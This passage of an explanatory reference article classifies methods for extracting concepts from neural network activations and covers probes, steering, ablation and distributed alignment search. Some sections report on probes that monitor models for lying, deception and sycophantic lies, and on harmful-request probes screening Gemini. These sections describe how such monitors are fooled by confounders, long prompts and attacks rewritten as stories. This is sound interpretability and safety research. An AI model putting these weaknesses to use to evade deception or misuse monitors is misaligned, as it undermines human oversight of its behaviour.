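# How methods for extracting concepts from neural networks can be classified

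## Activations, concepts and the two questions that sort the methods

A neural network processes its input in stages, each of which produces a new list of numbers. Concept extraction means searching these numbers for properties that a person can name, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, whether a review is favourable, or which year a text is about. The network learns its own internal code during training, so researchers have to work out afterwards what that code contains.

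*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces the search for concepts in neural networks back to Hinton's 1986 work on concepts spread over many units. It also cites Elman, who in 1991 used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to follow a small network's internal state through a sentence word by word. Classifiers that predict grammatical categories or sentence length from a layer's activations were popular between 2016 and 2019. By mid-2024, researchers were using sparse autoencoders, which need no labels, to look for concepts in networks with billions of parameters.

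Methods for extracting concepts take different inputs and rely on different assumptions, so two methods can give different results for the same network even if neither contains a mistake. Two questions separate most of these methods. Does the method use labels showing which inputs have the concept? And does it fit an explicit model of how concepts relate to activations, or compute a summary, such as an average, directly from the activations? Here, "network" means the system under study, and "fitted model" means the model the analyst adds.

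### Activations

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input, or for one token (a word or a piece of a word) when the input is text. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms each token's vector separately. Each takes a running vector, called the residual stream, as input and adds its own output to it. Barez and colleagues write the residual stream at a given layer as the vector for the input plus the sum of everything the attention modules and perceptrons have added so far.

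To study a concept, a researcher runs many inputs through the frozen network and saves one activation for each. The result is a table with n rows, one per input, and d columns, one per coordinate of the activation, where d is often in the thousands. Supervised methods need one more column, with the value of the concept for each input.

### Concepts and directions

Definitions of "concept" differ. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of work on image networks, defines a concept as any notion that can be described in natural language. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) adopts the same definition but also records two others. One is stricter and requires the concept to matter to the network's decisions. The other comes from symbolic AI and treats a concept as a logical predicate characterised by its relations to other concepts.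 Barez and colleagues define a concept more broadly, as a reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts and may have no human description.

The narrow definition of a concept is the practical one for sorting methods: a property of the input that a person can name, with two or more possible values. People have to name a property before they can label it. The definition leaves out properties that a network may rely on but nobody has a word for, and a method that starts from a list of named concepts cannot search for these. The values can be binary (past or present tense), categorical (which language) or continuous (which year), and some methods handle only binary values.

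The simplest approach is to look for a concept in a single neuron (one coordinate of the activation), but this often fails because many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, which is called polysemanticity. Researchers therefore look for a concept direction, a vector φ in activation space that represents the concept. The dot product φ·h measures how far an activation h lies along this direction.

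The idea that this should work at all is the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong version every concept has a direction, and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of them:

h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

Here αᵢ is the strength of concept i in input x. The weak version makes the claim for only some concepts. Barez and colleagues find decent support for the weak version because simple linear classifiers succeed on a wide range of concepts and networks, and adding a single vector to the activations can change behaviour in the intended way. They also list many counterexamples, including concepts spread over several interacting subspaces, and conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings. This matters for interpreting results because a method that looks for one direction will generally return one, whether or not a single direction represents the concept.

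According to a related hypothesis, superposition, a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. Their directions then cannot all be at right angles, so they overlap. For example, suppose three concepts are represented by unit vectors in a plane, spaced 120 degrees apart. An activation that contains only the first concept, at strength 1, gives a reading of 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along each of the others. The network can tolerate this interference if it can filter out small or negative readings. But if the first two concepts are both present at strength 1, their sum is exactly the third vector with its sign reversed, and the activation alone doesn't show which of the two it represents. Overlap causes few problems when few concepts occur at once, and more as their number grows. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions that are nearly at right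 angles.

Superposition is the main motive for sparse dictionaries and would explain polysemantic neurons, but it is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who showed that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons to represent each feature separately. Barez and colleagues add that dictionary methods can recover interpretable directions where there is no superposition. Finding polysemantic neurons or interpretable directions therefore doesn't by itself show that a model uses superposition.

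A concept direction is also specific to a layer, so anyone who reports one should state the layer. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, computed directions for 17 concepts at every layer of 29 language models. Each direction was the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, rescaled to length 1. Henry then divided each network into stretches around the layers where inputs with and without the concept were furthest apart, and compared the direction at the start of each stretch with the direction at its end. The mean cosine similarity was 0.285, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Estimation error alone would have given a value near 0.970.

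### Steering and ablation

A direction can predict a concept without affecting what the network does. To test whether it has an effect, researchers change the activations while the network runs. Steering adds a multiple of a vector v to the activation h, replacing h with h + αv. Ablation removes the component of h along v, replacing h with h − (v·h)v when v has length 1.

*Representation Engineering* (Zou et al., 2023) places these interventions in a sequence of four types of experiment. Correlation experiments check whether the direction predicts the concept on new data. Manipulation experiments stimulate or suppress the direction and compare the result with a baseline, looking for evidence of a causal effect. Termination experiments remove the direction and measure how much performance falls, as lesion studies do in neuroscience, to test whether the direction is necessary. Recovery experiments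 remove the concept completely, restore only that direction, and measure how much performance returns. Zou and colleagues also warn that a direction good for reading a concept may not be good for controlling it.

An ablation result means little without a comparison. In Henry's experiments, removing the concept direction cut the separation between inputs with and without the concept by 66.3% on average, against 0.07% for random directions. The concept direction had a larger effect than all ten random ones in every one of 472 combinations of network and concept. These results are clear evidence that the direction is special. Henry does not treat the ratio between the two percentages as an effect size, because removing a random direction in d dimensions cuts only about 1/d of the separation, so the ratio grows with the width of the network. The experiments measure a distance inside the network,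 so they provide evidence about where the network carries the concept, not about its outputs.

Steering a model with a direction also does not prove that the direction is the only structure that matters for the behaviour. Barez and colleagues give refusal as an example. A single direction can push a language model towards or away from refusing a request, while other equally important structures may remain undiscovered.

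### Does the method use concept labels?

A method is supervised if it uses labels for the concept's value in each input, and unsupervised if it does not. This split is well established in reviews of concept-based explanation. Schwalbe puts it first in a taxonomy of more than thirty methods, distinguishing methods where the analyst defines the concepts beforehand through sample data from those where the analyst extracts them from the activations. Supervised methods grew out of 2017 work that matched single filters of image networks to a fixed list of visual concepts, and two 2018 methods, Net2Vec and TCAV, that replaced the single filter with a vector. Unsupervised methods began using distributed representations a year later with ACE, which clusters the activations of image patches and treats each cluster as a candidate concept.

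Lee and colleagues keep the split and explain what each side is for. Researchers use labels to check whether a network encodes a concept they already have in mind. Without labels, they try to learn which concepts the network has formed, and someone must then look at the results and name them, so the human work comes at the end of the procedure rather than at the start.

"Unsupervised" also refers only to the absence of labels for the concepts. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), which covers networks that have concepts designed into them, describes a spectrum from fully supervised to fully unsupervised concept learning. Even at the unsupervised end, these networks train on labels for their main task.

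Papers disagree about whether the difference of means, which subtracts the average activation of inputs without the concept from the average of inputs with it, is supervised. An appendix to *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) lists it under unsupervised probes, although the procedure there starts from a set of positive examples and a set of negative ones. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) applies the same calculation to statements labelled true and false and classes it as supervised, as do Zou and colleagues. It is supervised on the definition above, because sorting inputs by concept is labelling. Building contrast pairs, meaning two inputs that differ only in the concept, is also labelling if one keeps track of which member is which. The difference of means doesn't train a predictor, which may be why it gets called unsupervised, so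 it is useful to ask separately whether a method fits a model.

### Does the method fit a model?

A method is model-based if it fits an explicit parametric relationship between activations and concepts. A classifier takes the activation h and returns a probability that the concept is present, while a dictionary approximates the activation from concept strengths. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) writes the dictionary as A ≈ ZD, where A is the table of activations, the rows of D are candidate concept directions, and Z holds the strength of each direction in each input. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) starts from a more general equation, Z = g(C), where Z now stands for the activation, C for the hidden concepts, and g for an unknown function that maps different settings of the concepts to different activations. With an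 equation like this, one can ask whether the data determine C.

A model-free method skips the equation. It computes means, distances, nearest neighbours or variance directly from the activations.

These two terms have no settled meaning in concept extraction. The nearest equivalents, from research on language models, are "classifier-free probing" in *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* (2023) and "parameter-free probing" in *Towards Transparent AI* (2025). Both surveys motivate these methods by noting that a trained classifier's results depend on which classifier the analyst picked and how well it trained. The main example they share is *DirectProbe* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021), which studies the geometry of labelled groups of activations without training a classifier. Both categories match "model-free" only loosely, since they also include a technique in which the analyst perturbs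 the input words and observes how the output shifts.

A closer parallel is *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021), which studies how further training alters the BERT family of language models. It applies both DirectProbe and a set of two-layer neural classifiers, each trained five times from different starting points, to the same representations. It describes both probes as supervised, so the distinction between model-based and model-free methods already existed within supervised methods, under other names.

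Three other fields use the same pair of words differently, and a reader who comes from one of them could easily be misled.

Brain imaging researchers commonly use the terms "model-based" and "model-free", but with different meanings from those used here. Farahani, Karwowski and Lighthall (2019), in *Application of Graph Theory for Identifying Connectivity Patterns in Human Brain Networks*, review methods for finding brain regions whose activity rises and falls together. Their model-based group includes methods that pick a "seed" region in advance and look for regions with a linear link to it. Their model-free group needs no seed and includes principal components, independent component analysis (ICA, which splits a signal into sources as independent of one another as possible), clustering and mutual information. *Mapping Brain Response to Pain in Fibromyalgia Patients* instead classifies methods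 by whether they assume a time course for the brain's response. In both papers, "model-based" means that the analyst specifies beforehand what to look for, which is closer to what this report calls "supervised". *A Novel Feature-Map Based ICA Model* lists sparse dictionary learning beside ICA and clustering. Like them, dictionary learning needs no seed or assumed time course, so an imaging researcher would probably call it model-free. In concept extraction it is model-based because it fits an explicit sum of directions.

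The terms "model-based" and "model-free" also have two meanings unrelated to concepts in activations. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, a model-based method uses a description of how the environment responds to actions, and a model-free method learns what to do without one. In work on network weights, *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a method model-based if it encodes a network's weights directly, and model-free if it characterises the network by its responses to a set of test inputs.

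### The four cells

Crossing the two questions gives four classes, each with a standard example.

| | Model-based | Model-free |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervised** | Trained probe: a predictor that learns to read the concept from activations | Difference of means: average with the concept minus average without it |
| **Unsupervised** | Sparse autoencoder: a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time | Clustering or principal components: groups of nearby activations, or directions of greatest variance |

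The label axis of the grid comes from the reviews discussed here, but none of them sets out the whole grid. This reference adds the model axis and crosses the two, and one can reasonably object to that definition. The best objection concerns the bottom row. Lee and colleagues treat k-means clustering and principal component analysis as kinds of matrix factorisation, and *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* holds that most unsupervised extraction methods are factorisations that differ only in their constraints. If so, clustering and sparse autoencoders belong in the same box of the grid.

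The mathematics behind that objection is correct, but the two boxes stay separate because the methods require the analyst to believe different things. The first principal component is the direction of greatest variance no matter how the data arose, even if no concept has a direction. A sparse autoencoder's directions are interesting mainly if activations really are, roughly, sums of a few concept directions. If they aren't, the method still returns thousands of directions, and it's unclear what they describe. Somebody who reads principal components as the network's concepts is also assuming a model of how the activations arose, so the line between the columns is blurry in that case.

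Model-free methods still make assumptions. Summarizing activations by their average assumes that the concept shifts the average, and would miss a concept that changes only their spread. Using Euclidean distance assumes that a unit along one coordinate matters as much as a unit along any other, so a few coordinates with large values can decide which activations count as close. Henry divides the distance between the two averages by the typical spread within each group, which is a sensible choice but can change which layer ranks first.

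ICA is a cautionary example from brain imaging. *Dynamic reconfiguration of macaque brain networks during natural vision* calls it a "model-free" algorithm, while *Analysis of Group ICA-Based Connectivity Measures from fMRI* describes it as a factor-analytic approach, meaning that it treats the recorded signal as a mixture of hidden sources. Farahani and colleagues note that it works less well when the sources aren't independent, and that the right number of components is disputed. ICA doesn't need a seed region, but according to *Future Directions for Chemosensory Connectomes*, some of the patterns it finds are not biologically plausible, so somebody has to sort through them.

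### Other ways of sorting

Existing taxonomies divide the field differently, mostly because they serve other purposes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) separates reverse engineering, which breaks a network into parts and then investigates what each part does, from concept-based interpretability, which starts with a list of concepts and looks for parts that match. This distinction is close to the label axis. Sparse dictionaries belong to reverse engineering, and probes to concept-based interpretability.

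Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, classify methods along four dimensions: whether a method observes or intervenes, whether it applies after training or shapes the training, how local it is, and how comprehensive it is. The grid subdivides one category in their scheme, methods that observe a network after training. The example methods in all four cells apply to a trained network, and each only observes it until somebody adds a steering or ablation test.

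The taxonomy with the most overlap comes from research on controlling language models. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 130 papers and describes each method as a pipeline. An identification step takes a network and a set of texts and returns a "concept operator", usually a vector, representing the concept. A steering function then uses the operator to change the activations or the weights. Between these two steps, the method assumes a geometry for the concept, such as a straight line or a curved surface. The survey distinguishes three kinds of identification. Input reading feeds in texts related to the concept and computes the operator from the resulting activations. Output optimisation scores the network's output and searches for a change in activations that improves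 the score. Unsupervised feature learning extracts internal features, then looks for the relevant one.

Input reading includes both trained probes and differences of means, so this scheme does not separate the two supervised cells. Output optimisation does not fit naturally into the grid, because its information about the concept is attached to the network's outputs. Wehner and colleagues' division is probably more useful for steering a model, while the grid is better for tracing a wrong answer back to the labels or the fitted model.

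### A running example

A small artificial data set makes it possible to compare the classes by hand. Each activation h has two coordinates:

h = c(1, 0) + d(1, 1)

The concept c is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The nuisance d, which is everything else that varies, is independent of c and Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4. For example, c could be tense, with +1 for past and −1 for present, and d could be how formal the sentence is.

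Written out, the first coordinate is c + d and the second is d. Four possible inputs look like this:

| c | d | Activation h |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 | (3, 2) |
| −1 | 2 | (1, 2) |
| +1 | −1 | (0, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−2, −1) |

The example satisfies the strong linear representation hypothesis by construction, and there is no superposition because the activation has two dimensions for two quantities. It is still awkward because the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) meet at 45 degrees, so the concept and the nuisance overlap in the first coordinate. The nuisance also has a standard deviation of 2, so it usually moves the activation further than the concept does. A supervised method receives h and c for each input, an unsupervised method receives only h, and neither receives d.

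## Trained probes: labels and a fitted predictor

Trained probes are the standard example of a supervised, model-based method. The analyst first chooses what kind of formula links activations to the concept, then fits its weights to labelled examples. Probes need little extra computation because the network computes the activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google uses probes to screen requests to its Gemini models for cyberattacks.

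### Fitting a probe

Probing starts from a table of activations saved at one layer, with a label for each input. For text, the analyst also chooses which tokens' activations to use, commonly the last token's or the average over all tokens. The analyst then fits a predictor to most of the examples, often 80%, and tests it on the rest.

For a binary concept with labels yᵢ of 0 or 1, the usual predictor is logistic regression. It turns each activation hᵢ into a probability pᵢ = σ(w·hᵢ + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and picks the weights w and the offset b that minimise

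L(w, b) = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

The sum is the cross-entropy, which is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The last term, called regularisation, penalises large weights. It matters because activations often have more coordinates than the data set has examples, and then some direction will usually fit the training labels perfectly, even random ones.

For a continuous concept such as a year, ridge regression replaces the cross-entropy with squared error:

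L(w, b) = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

Both are linear probes that produce a direction, w. A non-linear probe replaces w·h with a small neural network, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

Researchers often report a probe's performance as an AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen example with the concept a higher score than a randomly chosen example without it. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means the probe tends to give higher scores to examples without the concept.

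In a typical example, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) placed each of 306 true facts after an instruction to be honest and again after an instruction to be deceptive. Bajwa and Poesio cut off the last five words of each fact, so that the sentence could still end truthfully or not, and trained probes only on the tokens of the unfinished fact. These tokens are identical in both versions, so the probe has to use whatever the instruction changed inside the network. On held-out facts, three of their five probes for the language model Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 1.000.

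### Concept activation vectors

Researchers working on image networks developed the same procedure under another name. TCAV, the 2018 method that replaced single filters with vectors, starts with two sets of images supplied by the user: images that show a concept, such as stripes, and random images. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations at one layer. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept images' side, so it is the weight vector of a linear probe.

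TCAV then adds a step that ordinary probing lacks. Let f be the network's score for a class, such as zebra. For each zebra image, TCAV computes the derivative of f along v:

S = ∇f(h)·v

The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S is positive, meaning that a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. Any two sets of images produce some vector, even if a person could not name a difference between them. TCAV therefore repeats the training with many random sets and checks whether the scores differ reliably from those of vectors that separate one random set from another. The derivative is evidence of how the direction affects the zebra score, but only for very small steps.

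### The ideal probe for the running example

In the running example, an activation is h = c(1, 0) + d(1, 1), where c is the concept (tense) and d the nuisance (formality). A linear probe with weights w = (w₁, w₂) gives the reading

w·h = w₁c + (w₁ + w₂)d

The nuisance cancels if w₁ + w₂ = 0, and the reading then equals c if w₁ = 1, so the ideal probe is (1, −1). It subtracts the second coordinate from the first. For the four activations listed earlier, (3, 2), (1, 2), (0, −1) and (−2, −1), it gives 1, −1, 1 and −1, which are the exact values of c.

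The second coordinate is d, so on its own it contains no information about tense. It still gets as much weight as the first, because subtracting it cancels the formality. A probe's weights describe how to read a concept from the activation, which can differ from how the activation moves when the concept changes. This is one reason a probe's direction is often a poor steering vector.

Ridge regression finds the weights (1, −1) when it has plenty of data and no penalty. With λ = 1, the weights become (5/14, −4/14) and the reading is (5c + d)/14. The reading now depends partly on formality, and the probe gets the tense wrong for about 0.6% of inputs, those where |d| > 5 and d has the opposite sign to c. Regularisation protects against fitting noise, but it also changes the direction, so two analysts who use different penalties can report different directions for the same concept.

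### What a probe assumes

The derivation relied on three conditions that were true by construction but are not guaranteed in a real network: the labels gave the correct tense, a linear formula could recover the tense, and formality was independent of tense.

Two "lie probes" can be trained to detect different things if their labels rest on different definitions of lying. For example, a language model told to play a flat-earther may answer that the Earth is flat. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) labels that answer a lie because it contradicts what the same model says in its default assistant role. Someone who defines lying by the character's beliefs would label it honest.

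A bad choice of labels can also look like a problem with the formula. Othello-GPT is a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers first labelled each square as empty, black or white, and found that they needed non-linear probes to read the board. Linear probes succeeded in later work that labelled the squares as empty, mine or theirs, from the point of view of the player to move. A "mine" square is black on black's turn and white on white's, so its colour depends on both whether it is mine or theirs and whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of those two properties can compute it.

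A failed linear probe doesn't show that a network lacks a concept. The concept may, for example, lie along a curve, which requires a different kind of fitted model.

### When the probe learns the task itself

A more flexible probe can find more complicated encodings, but it can also compute the concept itself when the network never did. Suppose the concept is part of speech. Activations nearly always reveal which word the network is processing, so a large enough probe could memorise that "dog" is a noun and "the" is an article. Such a probe would score well on any network that keeps track of its input words, whether or not the network represents grammar.

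Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with a control task that a probe could solve only by memorising. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language network, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real parts of speech and 71.2% of the random tags right, a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP probe got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP's extra 0.1 points on the real task are therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar non-linearly.

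Linear probes can evidently memorise quite a lot, as the 71.2% shows. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered real accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, did not reliably help.

Measuring selectivity can also change which layer appears to encode a concept better. Probes on ELMo's first layer were more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's slightly higher accuracy may come from easier access to the word's identity.

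*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to using random tags as the comparison. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. A pure memoriser does best on a control task, and the task doesn't resemble natural language. I think this objection limits what selectivity can measure more than it undermines selectivity itself.

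Selectivity shows how much a probe could have memorised, and leaves open how much of its real accuracy came from memorising.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure of effort. Imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the activations make the labels easy to predict, a short message will do. In the online version of the code, Alice sends a small first block of t₁ labels without any compression. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, use it to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With K possible labels, the total length is

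L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(next block of labels | its activations)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that needs a lot of data before it predicts well pays for this in bits. A second version, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly, and the two versions agreed closely.

On ELMo's first layer, an MLP with two hidden layers reached 97.5% accuracy on real part-of-speech tags and 91.9% on random ones. These accuracies look similar, but the variational code took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. At the layer below, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), yet the real tags still had the shorter code, at 163 kilobits compared with 267. Description length thus distinguishes a regularity in the activations from memorisation without the analyst having to tune the size of the probe,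 but it doesn't show whether the regularity is the intended concept.

### When the probe follows a correlated property

Suppose that in the running example every past-tense sentence is formal, with d = 2, and every present-tense sentence is informal, with d = −2. Only two activations occur, (3, 2) and (−3, −2). The ideal probe (1, −1) separates them, but a probe in the direction (3, 2) can give the same scores with smaller weights, so regularisation leads to that direction instead. The resulting probe's reading is proportional to 3c + 5d, which depends more on formality than on tense. It classifies held-out sentences from the same source perfectly, but gets every informal past-tense and formal present-tense sentence wrong. If some of these mismatched sentences are added to the training data and regularisation is light, training gives the direction (1, −1) again.

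Lie detectors have failed in much the same way. Von Klinski and colleagues tested earlier truth, lie and deception probes on Llama 3.3 70B, using data in which truth and a suspected confounder point in opposite directions. In one test, the model had to compute 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appeared in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so only the wrong answer followed the formatting instruction. All but one of the probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39, well below chance, because they ranked the wrong answers as more truthful. The remaining probe scored 0.956 on this test, but 0.000 when the confounder was the belief of a character the model was playing.

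Von Klinski and colleagues addressed this problem by adding training questions where the instructions demand the wrong answer, so that truth no longer correlates with following instructions or with what the model is likely to say. The resulting probe, an ordinary logistic regression, scored 1.000 on all three confounder tests. These scores mostly show that the construction worked, since the new data target those confounders. The role-play result is more informative. When true and false answers both followed the same instruction to play, say, a flat-earther, the probe scored 0.976, against 0.885 for a probe trained on similar data without the added questions.

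Removing the known confounders still leaves any unknown ones. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, one of the earlier probes was nearly perfect on all three confounder tests but scored 0.171 on the role-play data.

An easier check is to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) makes this comparison for probes that detect harmful requests. On a test set whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, the probes beat the text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On a second set, the margin was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful, so they were partly detecting how harmful a prompt sounded.

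### When the inputs change

Held-out data from the same source can't reveal this kind of problem, so recent work relies more on tests with a different kind of input. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes kept an AUROC of up to 0.992 on scenarios where, as in training, only the context made an answer deceptive. On role-played conversations where the answers themselves differed, the best probe scored 0.706. Their probes for high-stakes situations scored 0.20 to 0.28 lower on more realistic conversations than on synthetic prompts.

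Sometimes the cause is the way a probe combines tokens. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens that were mostly harmless code with a cyberattack request inserted.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
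| Attention (learned weighting of tokens) | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Highest-scoring tokens only | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Attention within short windows, then the highest window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

When a probe averages its scores over a million tokens, a few hundred suspicious tokens barely change the result. Taking the maximum score solves this but makes false alarms more likely on long harmless prompts. Training on long prompts was 22 times as expensive, and the windowed probe is a compromise that doesn't require it. It still missed 42.46% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable architecture and diverse training data to generalise broadly.

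In other cases the direction itself is too narrow. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics). On Llama 3.3 70B, each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the other four. The same probes scored about 0.55, barely above chance, on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user, and on statements made after an instruction to be dishonest. A single linear probe trained on all of these cases together did well on every one, so a direction that covers them all exists, but training on one kind of truth did not find it.

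Ying and colleagues could account for almost all of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98) with a modified cosine similarity between two probes, w and u:

cos(w, u) = wᵀΣu / √(wᵀΣw · uᵀΣu)

Here Σ is the covariance of the test activations. The ordinary cosine gave only 0.56, because it includes thousands of coordinates along which the activations barely vary. The modified version equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If u separates the test data well, a probe whose scores correlate with u's should too, so the close fit is less surprising. Computing the modified version also requires a probe trained on the new domain, so it is more useful for explaining a transfer failure than for predicting one.

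*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reached a compatible result for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Linear probes still worked when trained and tested on each data set separately, so the information was still present, but its relation to the activations had changed. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) instead attributes a 37.9% drop in performance to correlated properties. Probes meant to grade language learners' proficiency had picked up the language and topic of the texts.

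Probes do sometimes transfer. In *Legible Failures* (2026), probes that detect when a model has mixed up which details belong to whom kept an average advantage of 0.100 over the model's own confidence under new vocabulary, filler text and amounts of interference. Tsatsos found that harm probes trained on a base model worked unchanged on models made by training it further. These successes mostly involve modest changes to a familiar task, so a good score on one new data set is limited evidence that a probe will work on the next.

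### When the network does not use the information

Even a perfect probe for the right concept shows only that the concept can be decoded from the network's activations. The network may have computed it for an earlier step and not used it afterwards. As Barez and colleagues put it, probing is best for generating hypotheses, which interventions can then test.

One such test is amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021 and which ablates whatever the probe reads. The running example shows why this is harder than it sounds. Ablating the ideal probe's direction (1, −1) turns the activation into

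(d + c/2, d + c/2)

The old probe now outputs zero for every input, but a new probe trained on the ablated activations would still predict the tense correctly about 60% of the time. Researchers usually respond by fitting new probes and removing their directions until a new probe can no longer predict the tense. Here, the second round removes (1, 1), which sets the whole activation to zero and so removes the information about formality as well. If the network's behaviour then changes, the loss of either property could be the cause.

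Real networks can hold many such copies. Ying and colleagues extracted five directions at right angles to one another, each of which predicted truth across all their domains. If ablating one of them doesn't change a network's behavior, the network may be relying on the others, so the result doesn't prove that the information is unused.

Activation patching replaces part of an activation instead of deleting it. The researcher runs the network on an input with the concept, records the activation's component along the probe's direction, and inserts it while the network processes an input without the concept. If the output shifts accordingly, the component contains information that the network uses. The general truth direction did poorly in another test, steering. On Llama-3.1-8B, domain-specific directions raised the log-probability of correct answers relative to incorrect ones by 0.05 on average,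 while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, but they fit Zou and colleagues' warning about using reading directions for control.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) makes the intervention part of the training. It is supervised, but its labels are the outputs the network should produce after the intervention. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, use pairs of sentences such as "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". Call their activations h₁ and h₂. For a direction a of length 1, the intervention replaces h₁ with

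h₁ + (a·h₂ − a·h₁)a

This replaces the first sentence's value along a with the second sentence's and leaves everything at right angles to a unchanged. DAS keeps the network frozen and adjusts a to minimise −log p("are") after the swap, summed over many pairs. Unlike a probe, which would learn to tell the two activations apart, DAS looks for the direction that makes the network output "are".

If later layers in the running example compute the tense as the first coordinate minus the second, swapping along (1, −1)/√2 transfers the tense perfectly, so DAS would find the same direction as the ideal probe. If later layers didn't use the tense, the probe would still predict it without error, but no swap could affect the output. Even a successful swap can also change the formality. Changing c from −1 to +1 in the activation (1, 2) produces (2, 1), which has the right tense but reduces the formality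 from 2 to 1, and this would affect any later layer that uses formality.

CausalGym compares DAS with six other ways of choosing a direction on 29 tasks about English grammar. Each method learned from 400 examples per task. Arora and colleagues then performed the same swap along each direction and measured the effect as a log odds-ratio, which is 0 if the swap does nothing and grows as the network shifts to the other sentence's continuation. They also adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, replacing the correct continuations with arbitrary words such as "dog" and "give". Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control. These are the 2024 results for Pythia-6.9B, the largest language model in the comparison:

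| Method | Effect (log odds-ratio) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference of means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| k-means clustering | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| First principal component | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS had by far the largest effect, but most of it also appeared when the required outputs were arbitrary. After correcting for this, linear probes had the largest effect, as they did for every model with at least 160 million parameters. DAS also found effects in a network at the start of its training, before it could have learned any grammar. The method uses the network's outputs to search for any direction that changes them as required, so, like a flexible probe, it can succeed even when the network hasn't learned the concept.

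Linear discriminant analysis uses labels, but it barely beat a random vector and did clearly worse than the two unsupervised methods. This may be because it corrects the difference of means for the spread within each group, and 400 examples are too few to estimate that spread across thousands of coordinates. The comparison covers only single directions and binary features of English grammar, so the ranking may differ for concepts such as deception or for methods it leaves out, such as sparse autoencoders.

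## Differences of means: labels without a trained predictor

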